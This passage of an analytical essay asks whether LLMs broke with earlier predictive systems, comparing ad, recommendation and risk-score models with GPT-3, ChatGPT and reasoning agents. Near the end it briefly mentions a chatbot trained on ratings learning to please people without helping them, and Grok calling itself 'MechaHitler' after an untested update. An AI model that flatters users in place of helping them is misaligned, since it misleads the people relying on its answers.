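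Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, went further with OneRec, which generates the IDs of the videos to show instead of handing candidates to a separate ranking model. According to He and colleagues, OneRec also uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, as InstructGPT did. Kuaishou reported in 2025 that OneRec increased the time people spent in its main app by 0.54% and in a lighter version by 1.24%. By this measure, replacing the two-stage design did not bring a much larger gain than adding PLUM to it.

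### Meta's advertising models

The most extensive use of these methods in advertising is Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. Despite the word "generative" in its name, GEM predicts how people will respond to ads. Meta (2025) trained it on ads and on people's activity across its services, then used it to train hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads people see. Google had similarly trained its 2022 click model to match a larger one.

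GEM has trillions of parameters, but most of them are embeddings for particular users, ads and other features. The network that combines them has only billions, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

Meta's engineers could not reuse software written for LLMs unchanged. Some people's histories contain hundreds of events and others tens of thousands, so padding them all to the same length would waste up to half of the computation. Click predictions are also sensitive to rounding errors. But the engineers found they could divide a history into blocks of 64 events and let each event attend only to its own block. For 6,400 events, this reduces the number of comparisons from 41 million to about 410,000. An LLM restricted in this way could not connect a question to a document several pages earlier, so GEM evidently needs much less from attention than an LLM does.

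Meta has also split some of the work between two models to save time. In *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a large transformer processes thousands of a user's past actions in advance and stores a summary. A faster model then combines the summary with recent activity to choose an ad. On past data, accuracy improved by a steady amount each time computation doubled, with no sign of levelling off.

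Meta attributes these gains to its newer models:

| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | Conversions +5% on Instagram, +3% in the Facebook feed |
| Larger ranking model on Instagram, since late 2025 | Conversions +3%, click-through rate +5%, for targeted users |
| Sequence models and other improvements, to August 2026 | Conversions +6% on Instagram and +3% on Facebook; Facebook ad clicks +3.5% |

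A conversion is a purchase or other action that the advertiser wants. The second row comes from Meta (2026), whose engineers built a ranking model with about a trillion parameters that still responds in around a tenth of a second. The rows may overlap, so adding them up would be wrong, and the last row doesn't separate the effect of the sequence models from that of Meta's other changes.

Meta had been merging its specialised ad models into larger ones since 2023, in a project called Lattice. When it extended Lattice to ads for apps in 2025, conversions rose by nearly 3%, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss*. GEM's gains are similar in size.

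TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports later, larger increases. Meta said its ad models and "AI-driven user understanding" contributed to a 15.7% rise in conversions and an 8.3% rise in Facebook ad clicks in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much any one method contributed.

### Does knowledge from text help?

The simplest way to use an LLM as a recommender is to describe a person's history in a prompt and ask what they would like next. Early results were poor. In a 2024 talk, Zhai and colleagues showed that a prompted LLM with no extra training scored 6.91 on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of a million film ratings, while the best specialised model scored 18.9.

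The measure, NDCG@10, is higher when a model places the right film nearer the top of its list. With one right film per user, a model scores 100 for putting it first, 50 for third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. The two results come from different sources, possibly with different test conditions, so the exact ratio means little. He and colleagues also mention a persistent gap, but they don't confirm it independently, because they cite the same study of prompted LLMs, by Yupeng Hou and colleagues.

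An LLM may recognize that two films are both about space travel, but it has not been trained on which films the same people tend to watch. Meta found a similar weakness when it gave its generative recommender only the content of posts. The recommender's hit rate was 11.6%, compared with 29.0% for the old model and 35.6% for a version of the recommender that used only people's interactions.

YouTube ran the clearest test of whether text helps once a model has behavioural data. It trained four versions of PLUM with the same architecture and measured how often the next day's video was among their top ten suggestions:

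| | Random starting parameters | Starting from a trained LLM |
|---|---|---|
| No continued training on YouTube data | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Continued training on YouTube data | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Continued training on YouTube data added 0.05 to 0.08. Starting from an LLM added 0.04 without that training and 0.01 with it. General knowledge from the web therefore helped much less than data from YouTube, though half of the YouTube data was text about videos, so the comparison doesn't show that text is useless. He and colleagues leave open whether the benefit of starting from an LLM came from understanding language or from a general skill at processing sequences.

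*Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM to predict which advertiser a user will buy from next, based on a written summary of the user's searches and purchases. On past data, further training raised the accuracy of the LLM's first guess from 35% to as much as 50%. Pinterest passes the predictions to its existing ad system as suggestions, but makes them only for active American users with recent conversions because running the LLM for everyone would cost too much.

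The same paper states that turning advances in LLMs into gains for recommender systems "remains rare", particularly in advertising. One example is Meta's early pilot of LLMs on Instagram, which increased conversions in apps by 1%, according to TheWrap.

#### One model for thirty tasks

LinkedIn's 360Brew comes closest to using an LLM as the whole ranking system. The model has 150 billion parameters and is built on the open model Mixtral (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025). Its prompt contains an instruction, a member's profile, the jobs the member applied for or ignored, and a question, such as whether the member will apply for a new job. The program compares the probabilities of the possible answers, and it could classify a film review the same way.

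One version of 360Brew handled more than 30 prediction tasks that LinkedIn had given to separate models, each maintained by its own team for years. On past data, it matched or beat those models. It also did about as well or better on four tasks it was not trained on, and its lead was greatest for members with little history, for whom knowledge from text should help most.

This is an increase in breadth like the one GPT-3 brought to language tasks. But all these results come from offline tests, and Sanjabi and Firooz call the model "pre-production". A model this large would also be expensive to run for every post and job on LinkedIn.

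### Did the trend break?

HSTU is the best candidate for a jump. Its improvement of 0.0137 in normalised entropy equals about 14 of the smallest gains that Meta considers significant. If Meta's engineers had previously achieved one such gain a month, HSTU equalled a little over a year of their work, or about three and a half years if they had achieved one a quarter. It would count as ten years of progress only if they had achieved fewer than three gains every two years, which seems slow for a team of hundreds. Meta hasn't published the rate, so this is only a rough bound.

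Faster improvement is harder to rule out. Meta says it quadrupled GEM's training computation in 12 months. If GEM followed HSTU's scaling curve, that would lower normalised entropy by about 0.007 and improve live results by 3% to 4%, close to the gains Meta has reported. To repeat this every year, Meta would have to keep quadrupling the computation or find more efficient methods. Older click models also improved every year through better features and training, and nobody outside Meta can say whether they improved more slowly.

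Meta's revenue growth shows little sign of a break. Third-quarter revenue grew by 23% in 2023, 19% in 2024 and, according to Meta (2026), 26% in both 2025 and 2026. Growth has been somewhat higher since GEM was introduced, but revenue also depends on the number of users, the number of ads and the state of the economy.

The live systems also show no difference in kind from earlier ones. PLUM still suggests videos, and GEM still helps predict who will respond to an ad. Companies introduced them to existing users, most of whom probably noticed nothing.

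Recommenders may have had little room to improve, since hundreds of engineers had already refined them and some of what people choose to watch is unpredictable for any model. The transformer could therefore have been essential to LLMs even though it brought smaller gains here. But if the architecture and greater scale were enough to produce a general system, Meta's recommender, which had both, should have become one. It learned from records of what people watched and clicked, and became better at predicting those choices. 360Brew could take on unfamiliar tasks because it also kept what an LLM learns from text and its ability to follow a written request.

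## Competing accounts of what changed, tested on the eight cases

In this table, "untestable" means that outsiders have no long enough record to judge by. It doesn't mean that nothing happened.

| Case | Ten-year jump? | Faster pace afterwards? | Jobs per trained model | Who chose it | Growth in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | Untestable | Untestable | One | Companies | Large |
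| Recommendation | None shown | None shown | One | Companies | Large |
| Risk scores | None shown | Untestable | One | Institutions | Small |
| Language models before ChatGPT | Google's claim for Translate, unverified | Untestable | Usually one | Users for Translate, Google for Search | Large |
| GPT-3 | No, two to five years on one test | Untestable | Many | Software developers | Over a hundredfold in parameters |
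| ChatGPT | Untestable, though use rose very fast | No, steady since 2024 | Many | Individuals | Small for the tuning |
| Reasoning models and agents | No, about two years | Yes, from 2024 | Many, including work in several steps | Individuals and companies | More computation per answer |
| LLM methods in ads and recommendation | Probably not | Untestable | One in live use | Companies | Large |

No case has a documented ten-year jump. In all eight, a program estimates how likely an outcome is, or how someone will respond, and somebody acts on the estimate. The cases differ in breadth, adoption and pace. One model could do many jobs from 2020, the general public took up such a model on a large scale in late 2022, and measured progress sped up in 2024. Anyone who believes in a single moment of change has to explain why these three changes were spread over four years.

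Most of the untestable cells belong to systems that companies keep private, while LLM developers compete in public on shared benchmarks. The LLM cases may look more eventful partly because more people were measuring them.

### LLMs as heirs of print and markets

Farrell and colleagues make the fullest case for continuity. They compare LLMs to market prices, among other things. A tin buyer doesn't need to know about a strike at a distant mine, because the price already reflects it, along with thousands of other facts. An LLM similarly condenses a vast body of text into a form that people can manipulate, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

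Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries "coarse-grainings", meaning that they leave out most of the detail. They put a recommender's embeddings and an LLM in the same class. On their view, a person who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is dealing indirectly with the thousands of applicants whose letters were in the training text.

Farrell and colleagues think that the models' success rests on libraries, the web and the people who rate answers, and that the learning algorithms are not really the key. The test on older systems supports an important part of this argument. Meta's recommender had a similar architecture and enormous scale, but it learned from clicks and remained a recommender. The history of translation also fits, since LLMs grew out of a program for translating sentences.

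The account's weakness is the width of its class, which includes both library catalogues and the printing press. Membership alone therefore gives little idea of how much an LLM will change. Farrell and colleagues accept this, remarking that Wikipedia was a new cultural technology but may have had limited effects. A reader could agree with everything they say about the nature of LLMs and still not know whether to expect effects on the scale of Wikipedia or the Industrial Revolution.

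They also deny that making LLMs larger will turn them into agents, a claim that fits the later cases less well. Shalizi, writing as CRS, argues that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. That seems right for GPT-3, but less so for a model that developers have trained on whether its code works, because its probabilities are no longer fitted to what people wrote. Shalizi allows for this in a footnote, where he says that developers can deliberately fit a distribution other than that of the training text and that he thinks the possibilities are huge.

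### Fast methods and slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of a method from the products developers build with it, and both from adoption and diffusion. They expect the wider effects to take decades, however fast methods improve. Narayanan's slides, in *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example for each stage: the LLM is the method, a code editor is the product, people making simple apps is the early adoption, and extreme personalisation is the eventual adaptation.

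Their analogy is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners did not gain much until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant training and organising workers differently.

Of the eight cases, risk scores best support Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They report that most predictive optimisation still uses regression with a small set of handcrafted features, and that transformers are "nowhere to be found". They give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that might arise.

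Epic's sepsis model is an awkward example for the paper to rely on. The paper attributes the model's failure to errors that are hard to catch in complex models with unconstrained features. But the model was a logistic regression, which belongs to the simple family the paper contrasts with modern methods. Its use of antibiotic orders as an input would have spoiled the test of any model, however simple. The case is good evidence that models need careful testing, but rather poor evidence that complexity is what holds hospitals back.

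The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress in AI. It dismisses the evidence from risk scores as a relic of 2010s debates. To use a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that the boldest users will determine the speed of adoption.

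It also argues that people may be less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. After an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into X, to call itself "MechaHitler", millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

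The 76% and 12% figures are hard to reconcile for a single profession. The most likely explanation is that "clinical decisions" covers far more than diagnosis. Results from surveys of AI at work similarly ranged from 18% to 78% depending on what they counted. The two sides disagree about the share of decisions that an LLM influenced, which neither figure measures.

The guide argues persuasively that an early rush of curious users, like ChatGPT's in its first two months, is a poor predictor of later success. It notes that Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast or faster, and that Threads then proved somewhat disappointing. But the guide also emphasizes how sharply ChatGPT's growth had slowed a year later, and that point is much weaker now that the service has over a billion weekly users.

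A forum post, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), objects differently, arguing that slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than the technology they adopt. A change could arrive gradually, even predictably, and still be unlike anything before it. This reasoning is valid, so difference in kind needs its own test. The post also argues that earlier tools complemented human thought while AI emulates it. That is a reason to suspect a difference in kind, but a program that recommends videos also does something a shop assistant used to do by thinking, so the distinction is less clear than the post suggests.

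### One model in place of many

Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford University supplied the terms this account uses in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. They describe a long process of merging, in which machine learning let engineers use one algorithm for many applications, deep learning one kind of network, and foundation models one trained model.

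The eight cases follow this order closely. Google's ad model and Epic's sepsis score both used logistic regression, but each had its own parameters. Google's teams later used similar neural networks for very different products and still trained each one separately. With GPT-3, the same parameters were used for every job, and only the prompt changed. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that every application built on a foundation model can inherit its defects.

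Their definition leaves the date of the break uncertain because it includes BERT, which still needed a separately trained copy for each task. If that kind of reuse is enough, the break came two years before GPT-3 and most people missed it. If one unchanged copy has to do every job, the break came in 2020, with GPT-3. Counting jobs per trained model favours 2020, but one could reasonably see BERT as half of the step.

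Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. They give the example of translation programs, which LLMs have made relatively trivial to build. But they say the effort does not disappear everywhere. For example, a social network's recommender system runs on increasingly general models, yet the surrounding software can amount to around a million lines of code.

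*AI is not normal technology* replies that recommenders did follow the general pattern, moving from comparing items by their characteristics to matrix factorisation, deep learning and transformers, with less manual work at each stage. On the million lines of code, it says that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Narayanan and Kapoor were making a point about effort, and the effort falls if a model can write the code, although the million lines are still needed and somebody has to check them.

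The claim that general models have replaced narrow ones is harder to defend. Companies still use specialised models to rank ads, choose videos and flag sepsis, and LinkedIn's attempt to use one LLM for thirty such tasks had only offline results. In 2020 GPT-3 was also worse than specialised systems at many language tasks. General models have displaced narrow ones mainly in work with text. Elsewhere, people have mostly used them for tasks for which nobody had built a predictor.

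### The chat window

Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models. He said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and that OpenAI had made the new one conversational, easy to access and designed to be helpful. If he is right, software developers already had the underlying capabilities that the public discovered in December 2022.

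The order of events in the ChatGPT case supports him, and so does a later change to the product. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. With GPT-5, that choice became automatic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that daily use of reasoning had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. GPT-5 was also a better model, and OpenAI changed the usage limits, so this isn't a clean experiment. Still, a better model alone could hardly have caused a sevenfold rise in a few days.

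Easy access also explains why the arrival of AI felt so abrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s they heard about the internet, waited for computers to become cheaper, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and had some practice by the time they paid for a connection. With a chatbot, people can try a new use as soon as they hear about it, so they keep having to decide whether to use it.

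But an easy interface had not led to mass adoption before. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and anyone could speak to it in ordinary words, but it could do only what Apple's engineers had prepared. A closer comparison is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) that Meta opened to the American public for free in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT. It drew attention mainly for its odd remarks. Meta had trained it for conversation, whereas OpenAI had trained its model to carry out all sorts of requests. A chat window seems to have been necessary for mass adoption, but the model behind it also had to be worth using.

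### Steady progress past a useful point

Progress can be smooth while its effects are sudden. Paul Christiano comes close to this account when he argues that weaker versions of a technology arrive first and earn money, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed how a slow rise in accuracy per token can look like a leap when whole answers are scored. The AI Futures Project, though known for predicting an intelligence explosion, says its model contains no discontinuities. It adds that continuous change can still be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

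The point at which a model becomes useful depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes. Handing it to an LLM and reading the result takes 10 minutes, which saves 50, but a mistake that slips through costs c minutes to put right. Using the LLM pays if

error rate × c < 50

| Cost of a mistake | Highest error rate at which the LLM pays | When the model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
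| 100 minutes | 50% | At the start |
| 1,000 minutes | 5% | After 3.3 years |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.5% | After 6.6 years |

The last column assumes that the error rate starts at 50% and halves every year. The model improves at the same rate throughout, yet people who draft routine letters find it useful more than six years before people who calculate doses of medicine. This would explain why workers use generative AI heavily for writing and less for care and safety. It would also produce the slow diffusion in hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor observe, even if hospitals were not especially resistant, although they explain it more by institutions.

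Google's switch to neural translation fits the account very well, because the company waited until the new method was clearly better and then changed over at once. The recent surveys of adoption fit it badly. If people take up LLMs whenever a model passes their threshold, faster progress should bring faster adoption, but the share of American adults using these tools kept rising at the same rate after 2024. The count of users may miss the effect, because somebody who already wrote emails with ChatGPT and now also uses it to analyse data has passed a new threshold without becoming a new user.

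The account is also too easy to apply in hindsight, since any surge could be explained by some threshold. It becomes a prediction only if somebody names the threshold beforehand. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they want to do something similar by turning their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to matter in a particular field. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for real-world effects but not always sufficient.

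### Training for results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that learning from human text was only a stage. They claimed that a system trained on what people wrote will struggle to go beyond what those people knew, while one that acts and observes the results can produce its own data. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated around 100 million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton put most of this new era in the future, but their argument implies that the important break is between imitating text and pursuing results.

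Reasoning models are the obvious evidence, because measured progress sped up with them. DeepSeek's pair of models is especially strong evidence, because the two differed mainly in training on results. An agent also decides what to do next, which no click model or translation system did.

YouTube's recommender is the awkward case for the claim that the break came with training for action and not with language modelling. Google was already training the recommender with reinforcement learning by 2018, and no dramatic change followed. This kind of training achieved much more once developers applied it to general language models. The claim is therefore at best half right, because training for action needed a capable language model to work on.

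Farrell and Shalizi say that LLMs are not optimisers, although developers use optimisers to train them. They cite Hägele and colleagues (2026), who found that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer: their failures grow more erratic instead of pointing consistently at some wrong goal. This is a useful warning against treating an agent as a single-minded planner. But an erratic system can still get a great deal done, so the finding doesn't refute the claim that training on results changed what the models are good for.

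### Where the accounts really conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once each account has its own question:

| Account | Question it answers | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs of print and markets | What sort of thing is an LLM? | Agents that reliably reach goals in situations unlike anything in their training text |
| Normal technology | How fast will society change? | LLMs taking part in most decisions in hospitals and courts within a few years |
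| One general model | What can one trained model do? | Separate specialised models regaining most language work |
| Access and interface | Why did use surge in late 2022? | Free, easy chatbots with weaker models failing to spread |
| Threshold of usefulness | How can steady progress look sudden? | Use that rises at times unrelated to the models' reliability |
| Training for results | Why did progress speed up in 2024? | Untrained base models doing as well when they get enough attempts |

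Someone could consistently believe that an LLM is a summary of human writing, that one such summary can do hundreds of jobs, that a chat window made it popular, and that hospitals will need twenty years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold several of these views. But the accounts conflict on at least two points that evidence could settle.

One question is whether training on results adds abilities or only brings out what the model had absorbed from text. If Shalizi's description also holds for reasoning models, the base model should already contain the solutions, even if it rarely produces them. Researchers can test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 - 0.99^256).

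Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this comparison in 2025. The models trained on results did better when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them, which favours continuity. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both findings could be true, since short training may sharpen old abilities while long training adds new ones. Developers have since greatly increased this kind of training, so the earlier result may have little bearing on current agents. Even if training only sharpens old abilities, the change matters to users, who want one right answer and can't pick it out of 256 attempts.

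The other factual conflict is between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project over how deeply LLMs have entered serious work. To settle it, a survey would have to sample decisions rather than count users. It could take a thousand diagnoses or sentencing recommendations, for example, and find out how many an LLM influenced and how many would have had a different outcome without it. Doctors and lawyers who use chatbots against their employers' rules have a reason to hide it, so logs would be better evidence than questionnaires.

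The access and threshold accounts also offer competing explanations of what changed in late 2022. BlenderBot's failure counts against access alone, and GPT-3's slow uptake counts against capability alone. We may never be able to separate the two effects, because OpenAI changed the interface, the price and the model within the same year, and nobody can rerun the release with only one of those changes.

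### Do lessons from recommenders carry over?

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is normal. For predictive systems, the practical question is whether two decades of experience auditing, regulating and improving recommenders will help with LLMs.

Farrell and Shalizi give a reason to think it will. Every system that condenses a complicated world leaves things out, and the omissions tend to favour somebody. They illustrate this with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trust what they bought without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with worse until the blend only just qualified for the higher grade, and they kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated and found it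 hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

An auditor can ask which differences a recommender or an LLM ignores and who profits from that, just as a farmer might have asked about the grades. The problem of choosing a target also carries over from recommenders to LLMs. Twitter learned that engagement is a poor guide to which political posts people want, and a chatbot trained on ratings can likewise learn to please people without helping them. A team that has spent years looking for a better measure than clicks has experience relevant to training LLMs.

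The AI Futures Project gives the best reason for doubt, though it was writing about the speed of adoption. Institutions bought the older predictors for a stated purpose, while individuals bring LLMs into their work without telling anyone. Wong and colleagues could audit Epic's sepsis model because it had one output, a threshold and an outcome to compare with the records. A doctor's conversation with a chatbot has none of these. Auditors can test the chatbot on standard questions, but they don't know which questions doctors ask or what doctors do with the answers.

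Farrell and Shalizi also say that companies can retrain an advertising model cheaply and often, while frontier LLMs change only at long intervals. That would give auditors of LLMs more time. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a company can rewrite an LLM's hidden instructions in an afternoon, so auditors may gain little time.

For regulation, whether LLMs mark a discontinuity depends on how they are used. An LLM that screens job applicants is doing predictive optimisation, so the objections to older risk scores apply to it with little change. Calling AI "normal" is not an argument against regulating its newer harms. The legal review site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes and misinformation.

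Experience with recommenders is least useful for agents. YouTube's recommender could only suggest videos, so its engineers had little reason to develop methods for limiting a system's actions. Narayanan and Kapoor draw such methods from other fields. Computer security has the rule of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what its task requires. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which regulators tightened after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010.
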